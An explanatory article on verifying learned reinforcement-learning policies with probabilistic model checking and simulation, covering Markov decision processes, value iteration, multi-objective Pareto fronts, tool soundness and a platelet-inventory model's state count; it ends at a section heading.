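# Exact and sampling-based verification of learned decision policies: memory limits, trade-offs and guarantees

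## Decision policies, Markov models and what it means to verify them

A decision policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation it can meet, such as which way a delivery robot turns at a junction or how much stock a warehouse orders on a Monday. Many policies now come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts a neural network to increase them. The resulting learned policy is a network that takes a description of the current situation as input and outputs an action. Nobody wrote down its rules, and we can't tell from a good average reward in training how often it will fail.

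Verifying a policy means using a mathematical model of its environment to determine how likely it is to reach its goal or end in an accident. Probabilistic model checkers build the model in memory and calculate the probability from it, which gives a more certain answer but takes more memory as the model grows. Sampling-based methods run the policy in the model many times and estimate the probability from the runs. They can use very little memory, but their estimates have a stated chance of error.

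The requirement to check is usually hard to express as a reward. A designer can penalize collisions, but Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, points out that this merely trades collisions off against progress. An engineer wants something closer to "with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches its goal without colliding on the way", which is a statement about whole runs. A large body of work checks only single decisions of the network. With an obstacle straight ahead, for instance, a tool can prove that no sensor reading within a given noise range makes the network choose "forward". Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification. They note that a policy can pass it at every step and still violate safety over a long run, because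 errors add up and the policy's own actions determine which situations it meets next. Verifying whole runs therefore also requires a model of the policy's surroundings.

### Markov decision processes and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the definition that Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, give, its core consists of

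- a finite set S of states, with one initial state s₀ in which every run begins;
- a finite set A of actions, of which a non-empty subset A(s) is available in state s;
- for every state s and available action a, a probability distribution over next states. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking a in s leads to s′, and for fixed s and a these numbers add up to 1.

Labels such as "goal" or "hazard" mark the states that a requirement refers to. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

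A delivery robot serves as a small example. It starts at a depot with a parcel and can take the *yard* or the *street*. The yard leads to delivery with probability 0.8 and to the robot getting stuck on a kerb with probability 0.2. The street always leads to a crossing, where the robot can *go* or turn *back* to the depot. If it goes, it delivers the parcel with probability 0.5, stays at the crossing with probability 0.4 and gets stuck with probability 0.1. The model therefore has four states, depot, crossing, delivered and stuck. The depot and the crossing have two actions each, and the other two states are final.

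A policy determines how actions are chosen, which the MDP leaves open. In general, it maps the entire run so far to a probability distribution over the available actions. A deterministic policy always puts all the probability on one action, while a randomised policy may spread it over several. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. A finite-memory policy also depends on its current mode, which is one of finitely many and could, for example, record how often the robot has already tried the crossing. A neural network that maps each state to one action is a memoryless deterministic policy.

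A policy that resolves every choice in an MDP turns it into a Markov chain, called the induced Markov chain. If the policy is memoryless and deterministic, the chain keeps only the action the policy chooses in each state. If the policy is memoryless and randomised, the chain combines the policy's action probabilities with the model's transition probabilities, as *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes. For example, if the robot tosses a fair coin at the depot, the chain goes from there to "delivered" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, to "stuck" with probability 0.1 and to the crossing with probability 0.5. A policy with memory makes the chain larger because each state must also record the mode.

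### Two values computed by hand

The reachability probability is the probability of ever entering a given set of target states. Take the policy that chooses *street* at the depot and *go* at the crossing, with "delivered" as the target, and let p be the probability of delivery from the crossing. One move later the robot has delivered, is still at the crossing, or is stuck, so

p = 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × p + 0.1 × 0.

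Hence 0.6p = 0.5 and p = 5/6, about 0.833. The street leads to the crossing with probability 1, so the value at the depot is also 5/6. The policy that takes the yard has a value of 0.8.

An expected reward is the average total of rewards that a run collects before it first enters the target. Rewards can also measure quantities to be kept low, such as time or fuel. If every move has a reward of 1 and the target is the end of the run, whether delivered or stuck, the expected reward is the expected number of moves. From the crossing, this number e satisfies e = 1 + 0.4e, so e = 5/3. From the depot, it is 8/3, or about 2.67, by the street and 1 through the yard. The street therefore gives a slightly better chance of delivery but a longer trip on average. A Pareto front is the complete set of such trade-offs that a model allows.

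The choice of target affects whether the expected number of moves is finite. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual convention of counting a run that never reaches the target as infinitely long. The expected number of moves until delivery is therefore infinite under both policies, because each has a positive probability of never delivering.

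### Checking one policy and optimising over all of them

How good a trained policy is is a question about a Markov chain, while what any policy could achieve is a question about the MDP. The two are easy to confuse because the same tools are used for both and produce the same kind of number.

The robot has four memoryless deterministic policies, few enough to list. Two take the yard and deliver with probability 0.8, whatever they would have done at the crossing. The policy that chooses *street* and *go* delivers with probability 5/6, or about 0.833. The policy that chooses *street* and *back* moves between the depot and the crossing forever and never delivers. The maximum over these policies is 5/6 and the minimum is 0. Memory does not raise the maximum. For example, a policy that tries the crossing twice and, if it is still waiting there, turns back and takes the yard delivers with probability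 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.828. Kwiatkowska and colleagues state that memoryless deterministic policies suffice for the best probability of reaching a target, and for the best expected reward on the way to it. More complex requirements can need memory.

In the model-checking literature, an MDP satisfies "the parcel arrives with probability at least 0.8" if that holds under *every* policy. The robot's model fails this test because of the one policy that shuttles forever. Finding *some* policy that meets the bound is called synthesis, which is easy in the robot's case.

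The probability of an outcome under one fixed policy can differ substantially from the best probability over all policies. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses a children's board game as its running example. The players pick four kinds of fruit and must clear all the trees before a raven reaches the orchard. The die sometimes lets them choose which fruit to take. The policy that is best for winning wins with probability 0.631. Under that policy, the probability of getting at least all the cherries in time is 0.773. The maximum over all policies is 0.912. Someone who had computed only the 0.773 might blame the die for a shortfall that comes from the policy's priorities.

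A learned policy can be compared with the maximum over all policies. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used a model of intensive-care treatment derived from about 17,000 patient records. Gross computed the highest survival probability that any treatment policy could reach in the model, then trained a policy and found that it reached this maximum. Without this comparison, a low survival probability could mean bad treatment or very sick patients.

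Counting how many individual decisions a network gets right is a poor substitute for either calculation, because a few wrong decisions in certain states can be enough to violate a requirement. In the work on weight-space programming, where a large language model writes a policy network's weights directly, Gross had the language model repair a network against a list of optimal actions. In one run, the repair raised agreement with the list to 98.4 per cent but broke the safety requirement on fuel reserves. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the network met the requirement again.

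Optimising over all policies is the harder task, partly because the equations are harder to solve. A Markov chain gives one linear equation per state, like the one for p above, and solving linear equations is routine. In an MDP, each state's value is the best over several actions, and which action is best depends on the values of other states, which depend on their own choices of action. Trying every policy is infeasible, since 100 states with two actions each already allow 2¹⁰⁰ memoryless deterministic policies, about 10³⁰. The task can instead be written as a linear programme, which minimises or maximises a quantity subject to linear inequalities. Linear programmes can be solved in polynomial time, but *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that beyond a few thousand states this often works less well than other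 approaches.

The other difficulty is size, because a program that optimises over all policies in the ordinary way has to store every state that *some* sequence of actions can reach. A single policy usually visits fewer. If the robot takes the yard, for example, it never reaches the crossing, so only three of the four states remain. COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies to a model checker, uses this to build a smaller model. It starts from the initial state, queries the network for its action in each state it reaches, and adds only the successors of that action.

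### Value iteration

The default method in the common tools is value iteration. It keeps one number per state, an estimate of that state's value, and recomputes all of them again and again from the numbers of their successors. With xₖ(s) for the estimate of state s after k rounds and r(s) for the reward collected in s, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, write the update as

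xₖ₊₁(s) = r(s) + max over a in A(s) of [ Σ over s′ of P(s, a, s′) · xₖ(s′) ].

In words: for each action, average the successors' current numbers, weighted by their probabilities; take the best action; add the reward. To minimise, replace max by min. For a reachability probability the rewards are zero, target states stay fixed at 1 and everything else starts at 0. On a Markov chain the formula works unchanged, with a single action to choose from. Applied to the robot's best chance of delivery, it gives these numbers:

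| Round | Depot | Best action at the depot | Crossing | Best action at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.800 | yard | 0.500 | go |
| 2 | 0.800 | yard | 0.800 | back |
| 3 | 0.800 | either | 0.820 | go |
| 4 | 0.820 | street | 0.828 | go |
| 5 | 0.828 | street | 0.831 | go |
| 6 | 0.831 | street | 0.832 | go |

Both values increase towards 5/6 without reaching it, so a program has to decide when to stop. The depot's value stays at 0.800 for three rounds and then rises again, so a pause does not show that a value has converged. For years, tools stopped when the values had nearly stopped changing, and Hartmanns and colleagues show how inaccurate the results can be. On a small model built to be difficult, this simple form of value iteration returned minimal and maximal probabilities of 0.247 and 0.500, when the true values are 1/3 and 2/3.

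Newer variants are sound, meaning that they guarantee a bound on the error. Interval iteration, for example, runs a second sequence of estimates that starts at 1 and comes down, and it stops when the upper and lower estimates are close enough. If the upper estimates for the robot's depot and crossing both start at 1, they stay there, because *street* copies the crossing's 1 to the depot and *back* copies the depot's 1 to the crossing. The algorithm must therefore first find such loops and merge each into a single state. Chatterjee and colleagues give 10⁻⁶ as the typical permitted gap between the bounds, so "exact" verification mostly means a calculation on the whole model with a tiny error. It is also possible to calculate with true fractions, but they can grow very long and slow the calculation down.

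Value iteration stores one number per state. At eight bytes each, the estimates for a hundred million states take 800 megabytes, and the transition table needs additional memory. According to Brázdil and colleagues, models with more than a few million states are out of reach for value iteration because they require too much memory and time.

### Simulation

Simulation avoids storing the model. A program starts in the initial state, applies the policy and draws each next state at random with the model's probabilities until the run ends. It repeats this many times and reports the share of runs that succeeded. A thousand runs of *street* and *go* would deliver about 833 parcels. This method is called statistical model checking, and since the program holds little more than the current state and a few counters, its memory use stays constant however many states the model has. It returns an estimate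 with a confidence interval, a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Rare events take many runs to observe, about a million for a failure that happens once in a million runs. Simulation also needs a policy, because an open choice has no probabilities to draw from. One can try many policies and keep the best, but as Brázdil and colleagues stress, this gives only a statistical lower bound on what is achievable, so it remains unknown how much better an untried policy might be.

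### What goes into a model checker

A model checker takes two inputs, a model and a property. Nobody types in millions of states by hand. The model is a short text in a special-purpose language, and the most widely used one belongs to the tool PRISM. The whole robot fits into a few lines:

```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0; // 0 depot, 1 crossing, 2 delivered, 3 stuck
  [yard]   s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=3);
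  [street] s=0 -> 1:(s'=1);
  [go]     s=1 -> 0.5:(s'=2) + 0.4:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [back]   s=1 -> 1:(s'=0);
  [end]    s>=2 -> 1:true;
endmodule
label "delivered" = s=2;
```

Each command has an action name in brackets, a condition for when the action is available, and, after the arrow, the possible outcomes with their probabilities. The property is a line such as `Pmax=? [ F "delivered" ]`, a query for the maximum probability of eventually reaching a state labelled "delivered". The program builds the states itself from the text, starting with the initial state and following every command that applies.

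The robot model has a single variable, but real models have many. A state is one combination of values of all the variables, so the number of possible states is the product of the numbers of values each variable can take. The orchard game of Volk and colleagues takes about a hundred lines to describe. It has four trees with up to four pieces of fruit each, a raven at most five steps away and a die, which makes 22,469 reachable states. Changing two constants, to ten pieces per tree and a raven nine steps away, adds no lines but raises the count to 936,969. With twenty pieces per tree, it exceeds twelve million.

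Three tools recur in the cases that follow. PRISM is both a model checker and a language. Storm is open source and about ten years old. It reads the PRISM language among others, and users can control it from Python. COOL-MC uses Storm for its calculations. The Modest Toolset, in development since 2008, is a family of programs with its own modelling language. One program, mcsta, checks models exhaustively and can move data to disk, while another, modes, simulates them.

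*An Overview of Modest Models and Tools for Real Stochastic Timed Systems* (Hartmanns, 2022) describes a case in which both programs reached their limits. The model represented four routers on a computer chip and was used to study how likely certain patterns of electrical noise were within a given number of clock cycles. In full detail, mcsta could analyse no more than four cycles. After the modellers simplified the routers' buffers and postponed random choices until they mattered, it could analyse thirty under steady traffic. Simulation could handle the size of the model, but it was of limited use because the noise events were so rare under the same traffic.

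## A delivery robot with two goals: how exact trade-offs are computed

A robot that delivers more reliably usually uses more energy. A model checker that optimises a single number can find the most reliable policy or the one that uses the least energy, but it can't show how much more energy each gain in reliability requires. Multi-objective model checking computes that trade-off. The example below is made up and simple enough to check by hand. A robot decides once, at its depot, whether to stay there, drive the direct route, or take a detour around a busy junction.

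| Choice | Probability of success | Expected energy |
|---|---|---|
| stay | 0 | 0 |
| direct | 0.90 | 2 |
| detour | 0.99 | 5 |

One pair of values dominates another if it is at least as good for both goals and better for one. None of the robot's three choices dominates another. A pair is achievable if some policy does at least that well on both goals. The Pareto front is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates.

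Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, distinguish three queries. An achievability query sets a bound for every objective, such as success of at least 0.95 with an expected energy of at most 4, and the answer is yes or no. A numerical query leaves one value open: how high can success go if expected energy stays at or below 4? A Pareto query returns the whole front. In the notation of PRISM's *Multi-objective properties*, a page of the tool's manual, the numerical query is a single line, where C stands for the total over the whole run:

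```
multi(Pmax=? [ F "delivered" ], R{"energy"}<=4 [ C ])
```

Neither route alone meets the bounds of 0.95 on success probability and 4 on expected energy, because the direct route succeeds too rarely and the detour uses too much energy. A robot that picks the detour with probability 2/3 and the direct route with probability 1/3 meets both bounds. It succeeds with probability 2/3 × 0.99 + 1/3 × 0.90 = 0.96, and its expected energy is 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 2 = 4. The answer to the achievability query is therefore yes, and the answer to the numerical query is 0.96.

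The 4 is an average over runs. If each route always uses a fixed amount of energy, no trip uses exactly 4 units, and a robot with a four-unit battery would run out of power on two trips out of three. If the limit must hold on every trip, the modeller has to express it differently, for instance by including the battery level in the state.

### The linear programme

Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to find such mixtures in any MDP with a linear programme. They had presented a shorter version at a conference in 2007. The programme has one variable y(s, a) for each state s and action a, which stands for the expected number of times a run visits s and takes a there. For the robot, the achievability query becomes

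- y(stay) + y(direct) + y(detour) = 1
- 0.90 · y(direct) + 0.99 · y(detour) ≥ 0.95
- 2 · y(direct) + 5 · y(detour) ≤ 4

with no variable below zero. Each run makes its decision at the depot once, so here the variables are simply the probabilities of the three choices, and 0, 1/3 and 2/3 satisfy every line. To answer the numerical query, the solver drops the second line and maximises its left-hand side instead. The 2008 programme covers only probabilities. The energy line uses an extension to expected rewards from 2011, which *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems* introduced together with an implementation.

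With more than one state, the first line turns into a set of flow constraints, one per state. The expected number of departures from a state, minus the expected number of arrivals, must equal the probability of starting there:

Σ over a of y(s, a) − Σ over s′, a′ of P(s′, a′, s) · y(s′, a′) = 1 if s is the initial state, and 0 otherwise.

The earlier model with the yard and the street shows why this works. Its robot chooses *yard* or *street* at the depot and *go* or *back* at the crossing, and *go* leaves it waiting at the crossing with probability 0.4. The constraints are

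- depot: y(yard) + y(street) − y(back) = 1
- crossing: y(go) + y(back) − y(street) − 0.4 · y(go) = 0

A run stops at its first delivery, so the expected number of arrivals at "delivered" equals the probability of ever arriving, which is 0.8 · y(yard) + 0.5 · y(go). Under the policy that takes the street and goes, y(street) = 1 and y(go) = 5/3, so this probability is 5/6, which matches the hand calculation. The sum of all the variables is the expected number of moves, 8/3. The same variables therefore give both the success probability and the expected trip length, and each further objective adds only one more line.

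A solution also determines the policy. In state s, the policy takes action a with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of y(s, ·) over all actions in s. In states with no expected visits, the policy can take any action.

A robot that shuttles forever between the depot and the crossing visits both infinitely often, so no finite y describes its policy. Etessami and colleagues first delete all states from which no target is reachable, such as "stuck". They then prove that any achievable combination of probabilities is also achievable by a policy that keeps some chance of reaching a target from every remaining state. Such a policy has finite expected visits, so the linear programme can exclude endless shuttling without losing any achievable combination.

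### Convexity and corners

Suppose two policies have different values, and the robot tosses a biased coin once, before it sets out, to decide which one to follow for the entire run. Its success probability and expected energy are then weighted averages of those of the two policies. By changing the bias, the robot can achieve every point on the straight line between the two policies' values. The set of achievable values is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line between any two of its points, so its front can curve outwards but not inwards.

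The robot's Pareto front consists of two line segments, one from (0, 0) to (0.90, 2) and one from there to (0.99, 5). Each extra unit of energy adds 0.45 to the success probability along the lower segment, but only 0.03 along the upper one.

The corners of a front come from deterministic policies. Each corner has a higher value than any other achievable point for some weighted sum of the objectives. A weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, and for a single reward some memoryless deterministic policy is always optimal, so that policy must sit at the corner. Etessami and colleagues use nearly the same argument to prove that memory brings no advantage when every run ends at its first target. If a policy with memory reached a point outside the set that memoryless randomised policies can achieve, it would have a higher weighted sum than all of them for some choice of weights, which would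 contradict the single-reward result.

The number of corners is finite because there are only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, but it can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states. Etessami and colleagues construct a family of models with n states and only two goals whose fronts have at least n^(c·log n) corners for some constant c, so no algorithm can list all the corners in polynomial time. An algorithm can, however, compute an approximation in polynomial time, which is a set of achievable points such that no achievable point beats all of them by more than a chosen factor, such as 1.01.

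### Searching with weight vectors

The linear programme has as many variables as the model has state-action pairs, and general-purpose solvers struggle with large programmes. Forejt and colleagues replaced it with a series of single-objective problems that value iteration can solve. Each problem has its own weight vector, which contains one non-negative weight per objective, with the weights adding up to 1. For each problem, the method finds a policy that maximises the weighted sum of the objectives, then computes what that policy achieves on each objective separately.

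The score of each of the robot's choices is w₁ × success − w₂ × energy, because energy counts negatively. The table shows the weights scaled up to whole numbers, which doesn't affect which choice has the highest score.

| Solve | w₁ | w₂ | stay | direct | detour | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 | detour |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −5 | stay |
| 3 | 500 | 99 | 0 | 252 | 0 | direct |
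| 4 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 0 | −25.2 | stay, direct |
| 5 | 100 | 3 | 0 | 84 | 84 | direct, detour |

Solves 1 and 2 optimise each objective alone and find the detour and staying put. By choosing randomly between these two, the robot can reach any point on the line from (0, 0) to (0.99, 5). To look for something better than the line, the algorithm picks the weights perpendicular to it, which give both ends the same score. This means 0.99 · w₁ = 5 · w₂, so the weights are in the ratio 500 to 99, or about 0.835 and 0.165 when they add up to 1. With weights of 500 and 99, the direct route scores 252 and the two ends score 0, so the direct route is a new corner.

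Every solve also provides an outer bound. The highest score in solve 3 is 252, so 500 × success probability − 99 × expected energy is at most 252 for every policy. After three solves, the true front must lie between the inner line through the three known points and the outer limits from the three best scores. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.99 and uses only about 2.45 units of energy, for example, has not yet been ruled out. Solves 4 and 5 use the weights perpendicular to the two pieces of the inner line, and neither finds a policy that scores higher than the ends of its piece. The inner and outer bounds now coincide, so the front is known exactly after five solves. On larger models, the search stops when the distance between the bounds falls below a threshold, which Forejt and colleagues set to 10⁻⁴.

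The same calculation can show that a requirement is impossible. Suppose someone asks for success of at least 0.97 with an expected energy of at most 4. With the weights of solve 5, any policy that met this requirement would score at least 97 − 12 = 85, but the best score of any policy is 84. Solve 5 alone therefore shows that no policy can meet the requirement, even with memory or randomness.

The values in the table also determine which policy is optimal in reinforcement learning when a designer rewards a delivery with 1 and subtracts a penalty c per unit of energy. The detour is optimal when c is below 0.03, the direct route when c is between 0.03 and 0.45, and staying at home when c is above 0.45. Raising the penalty from 0.44 to 0.46 therefore changes the optimal behaviour from delivering nine parcels in ten to never leaving. No penalty makes the mixture with values (0.96, 4) better than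 both of the policies it combines, because its score always lies between theirs.

Each solve uses ordinary value iteration, with the weighted sum of the objectives' rewards as the reward. Once the values converge, the algorithm fixes the best action in every state and runs a separate iteration for each objective under that policy. It therefore stores several numbers per state, and more as objectives are added. For objectives with a deadline, such as "deliver within 50 steps", the algorithm adds a phase that counts backwards from the deadline and may choose a different action at each step. Linear programming handles deadlines badly because the model's state would need to include a step counter.

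Objectives without a deadline must all be maximised or all be minimised, because plain iteration is unreliable when positive and negative rewards mix over an unlimited run. The robot's two objectives break this rule. A small change to the model fixes the problem by turning "maximise success" into "minimise failure".

### The 2012 measurements

Forejt and colleagues built the method into PRISM and compared it with the linear-programming implementation from 2011 on a PC with 8 GB of memory. These are some of their times for numerical queries with two objectives:

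| Model | States | Linear programme | Weight vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address assignment in a network, with deadline | 29,572 | 5.25 s | 1.69 s |
| Task scheduler | 31,965 | 59.15 s | 6.10 s |
| Consensus protocol, three processes | 61,017 | 144.06 s | 0.87 s |
| Consensus protocol, three processes | 181,129 | out of memory | 2.83 s |
| Task scheduler | 2,457,510 | out of memory | 3,938.94 s |

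The largest speed-up was about 150-fold, and the largest models solved with the new method were about 20 times bigger than the largest that could be solved with the linear programme. The gains vary widely, and the first row shows only a factor of three. Much of the advantage comes from needing few solves per query. None of the numerical queries in the study took more than eight, although a front can in theory have a vast number of corners.

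A third objective makes the front take much longer to compute. In a model of agents that form teams, with 907,993 states, the front for the probability of completing one task and the expected size of the successful team took six points and 12.66 seconds. Adding the probability of completing a second task raised this to 57 points and 141.76 seconds. With three objectives, the front is a surface instead of a line, so it can have many more corners.

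The consensus and address-assignment models come from work on assume-guarantee verification, which avoids building a model of the whole system. An engineer checks one component at a time under an assumption about the others, for example that another component fails with probability at most 0.02. Etessami and colleagues describe this as a multi-objective problem in which the component passes if no policy satisfies the assumption while violating the guarantee.

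*Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) lists later extensions of the approach to continuous time and to models with uncertain transition probabilities, and adds a method that optimises a convex function of several total rewards.

### One bit per goal

In the robot examples, a run ends at delivery. In many models, a run can reach several goals one after another, so the best next action can depend on which goals it has already reached. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with six states and two goals. A deterministic policy that looks only at the current state can reach the goals with probabilities (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.7, 0.7). A policy that takes one action on its first visit to a certain state and another on later visits achieves (1, 0.8), which is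 better than (0.7, 0.7) for both goals.

The 2012 method adds this memory to the model by giving each state one extra bit per goal, which is 0 until the run first enters the goal and 1 from then on. Switching the bit to 1 earns a reward of 1, so the expected total of this reward equals the probability of ever reaching the goal. Without the bit, a run would earn the reward every time it entered the goal. Because the bits are part of the state in the enlarged model, memoryless policies suffice again.

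With d goals there are 2^d combinations of bits, so the number of states can grow by a factor of up to 2^d. A model with a million states can grow to eight million with three goals, and to about a billion with ten. The actual factor is often lower, because some combinations of bits may be unreachable in some states. A total such as the robot's energy needs no bit, but the rewards in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) do, because they stop accumulating at a goal.

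Requirements on the order of events, such as "every request eventually gets a response", enlarge the model further because the checker must combine the model with an automaton. This is a small machine that follows the run and records how much of the requirement remains to be met.

According to Delgrange and colleagues, the achievability question can be answered in polynomial time for any fixed number of objectives. If the number of objectives can grow with the input, the question is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

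### Policies without randomness

Engineers often have good reasons to reject a randomised policy. Delgrange and colleagues mention that randomness makes faults harder to reproduce, that people in medicine are wary of it, and that a manufacturer wants all units of a product to have the same design. But the problem becomes NP-complete when only memoryless deterministic policies are allowed, even with two objectives and even though there are finitely many such policies, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

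The proof builds a model from a list of numbers, such as 2, 3 and 7, which add up to 12. From the initial state, the model moves to one of three states with probabilities 2/12, 3/12 and 7/12, and in each of them a deterministic policy chooses either a left or a right goal. Suppose the policy must reach each goal with a probability of at least 1/2. The two probabilities add up to 1, so each must be exactly 1/2, and the policy must choose left in states whose numbers add up to 6. No selection from 2, 3 and 7 adds up to 6, so no deterministic policy meets both requirements. A randomized policy can meet them by tossing a fair coin in whichever state it reaches. Deciding whether some selection from a list has a given sum is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete and can be hard to solve for hundreds of large numbers. A fast method for deterministic policies would solve it too.

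Weight vectors can also miss some of the best trade-offs when the robot may not randomise. Suppose the direct route succeeded with probability 0.35 instead of 0.90. Taking the detour with probability 0.4 and staying otherwise would cost the same 2 units on average and succeed with probability 0.396, so the direct route would no longer be on the front. For a robot that may not randomise, the direct route would still be the best choice within a budget of 4 units, but no weights would select it, because either staying or the detour would always score higher.

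Delgrange and colleagues therefore use mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables can take only whole-number values. Each pair of state and action has a variable that is 1 if the policy takes that action in that state and 0 if it doesn't. Storm and the commercial solver Gurobi together computed approximate fronts for 13 benchmarks, even though the number of deterministic policies often exceeded 10^10,000. These models had up to tens of thousands of states, whereas the 2012 method, which allowed randomisation, had handled over two million.

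A learned network that picks one action per state uses no randomness, so it may fall short of the front however well it is trained. With a budget of 4 units, the best such network for the made-up robot succeeds with probability 0.90, while the front reaches 0.96. It is fairer to compare the network with the front's corners, provided that its input includes which goals the run has already reached.

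### What "exact" means

Researchers call all these methods exact to distinguish them from sampling, but the methods differ considerably in reliability. In the strictest sense of the word, the program calculates with exact fractions and uses an algorithm that ends at the true solution. Storm has such a mode, and D'Argenio and colleagues used it for reference results where they could.

Other programs use sound variants of value iteration, which limit the error by computing lower and upper bounds on the true value. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, developed a variant that does not need starting values for both bounds. A sound multi-objective method accounts for these errors when it computes the Pareto front, building the inner bound from values that the policies certainly achieve and the outer bound from scores that no policy can exceed.

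The 2012 experiments used the weakest kind, plain value iteration that stops when no value changes by more than 10⁻⁶. Forejt and colleagues report that smaller thresholds led to very similar results, which is reassuring for their benchmarks but does not bound the error. Plain iteration missed the true values by a wide margin on the small, difficult model in the practitioner's guide by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues. With two objectives, the direction of the error also matters. A total that starts at zero and stops growing too early is too low. This is cautious for success but too optimistic for energy, and a point whose energy value is too low may lie beyond the true front. If the best weighted score is too low, the program may reject a requirement that some policy meets.

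Rounding affects even the sound methods if they use ordinary computer arithmetic. Most tools store numbers with a limited number of digits for speed, as Hartmanns explains in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*. Users need to trust a tool less if it supplies evidence with its answer. In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) developed certificates that let a separate program check multi-objective answers.

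Such checks are useful in practice because the tools contain errors. In *The State of Multi-Objective Model Checking*, van Wijk (2024) found several mistakes in leading model checkers, traced their origins and fixed most of them. Van Wijk also reimplemented the most common published algorithms in the Modest Toolset and found mistakes in some of the papers.

Some disagreements have a different cause. D'Argenio and colleagues report that current multi-objective tools return inconsistent results on models with end components, which are sets of states that a policy can stay in forever. They attribute this to semantic issues, meaning that the question can be read in more than one way. Published definitions do differ on how to score a run that never reaches its goal. Delgrange and colleagues add up the reward it collects, while D'Argenio and colleagues give it an infinite penalty.

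For the made-up robot, two programs can both calculate correctly and still produce different fronts, depending on how they treat runs that never end. Suppose "stay" means that the robot waits at the depot forever without using energy, and the energy objective counts consumption until the robot delivers the parcel or fails. If a program adds up the energy used, staying has a value of 0 and is a corner of the front. If it assigns infinite energy to endless runs, staying is no longer on the front, and the lowest possible energy is 2.

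Hartmanns, Quatmann and van Wijk address the reliability of the tools in *Tools and Algorithms for Sound Multi-Objective Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026). Their method narrows the front from inside and outside, and RWTH Aachen's *1-2-3 Papers at Formal Methods 2026* describes the results as converging to sound ones. The Modest Toolset's mcsta now implements the method, and D'Argenio and colleagues used this implementation as a reference where Storm's exact mode was impractical. In their own experiments, D'Argenio and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by using only models in which every policy eventually ends the run with probability 1.

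## Platelet ordering: how the state count grows and how fixing the policy shrinks it

Platelets are the blood cells that stop bleeding, and hospitals give them to patients with cancer or heavy blood loss. They keep for only about five days, so a blood bank has to throw some away if it orders too many and may run out if it orders too few. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC: Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Platelet Inventory Management*, trained a neural network to place the daily orders of a regional blood bank in the Netherlands and then computed how likely the bank was to run out. The model of the blood bank has about 1.7 million states, but only about 5,000 of them can occur under the trained policy.

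### Eight variables, 1.7 million states

A state of the blood bank consists of eight variables:

- the day of the week, with 7 possible values;
- the number of units in stock with one, two, three, four and five days of shelf life left, which makes five variables with values from 0 to 30;
- today's order, which arrives the next morning, from 0 to 30 units;
- the phase of the day, which is either "order" or "demand".

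One unit stands for four pools, and each pool is a pack of platelets from several donors. Each day takes two steps. First the policy picks an order size, then the model draws the day's demand at random, from 0 to 20 units. Average demand ranges from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays. The blood bank hands out its oldest units first, discards expired units and receives the order.

The stock needs five variables because ten units that expire tonight are worth much less than ten fresh ones. Multiplying the ranges of all eight variables gives 7 × 31⁶ × 2, or about 12.4 billion combinations. Most of them can't occur, because the store holds at most 30 units and an order may only fill the free space. There are also no orders at weekends, so after the first week the blood bank never has units with four or five days left on a Monday. Storm finds 1,684,220 reachable states and 20,369,593 transitions,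 each of which is one possible next state with its probability.

To see how quickly such numbers grow, it helps to count only the possible stocks. Imagine a row of 30 places and five dividers that split it into six groups, one for each age and one for the empty shelf space. The row has 35 positions, and any 5 of them can hold the dividers. The number of possible stocks is therefore

(35 × 34 × 33 × 32 × 31) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 324,632.

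The same formula shows what a more detailed model would cost:

| Age classes | Capacity | Possible stocks | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 units | 324,632 | – |
| 6 | 30 units | 1,947,792 | 6-fold |
| 5 | 60 units | 8,259,888 | 25-fold |
| 5 | 120 units | 234,531,275 | 722-fold |

Doubling the capacity roughly doubles the range of each of the five numbers, so the count grows by a factor not far below 2⁵ = 32. The last row describes the same store as the first but counts every pool separately instead of in fours, which makes the model very large even for this small store. Gross took the grouping from the earlier work by Haijema and colleagues on which the model is based.

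### From transitions to megabytes

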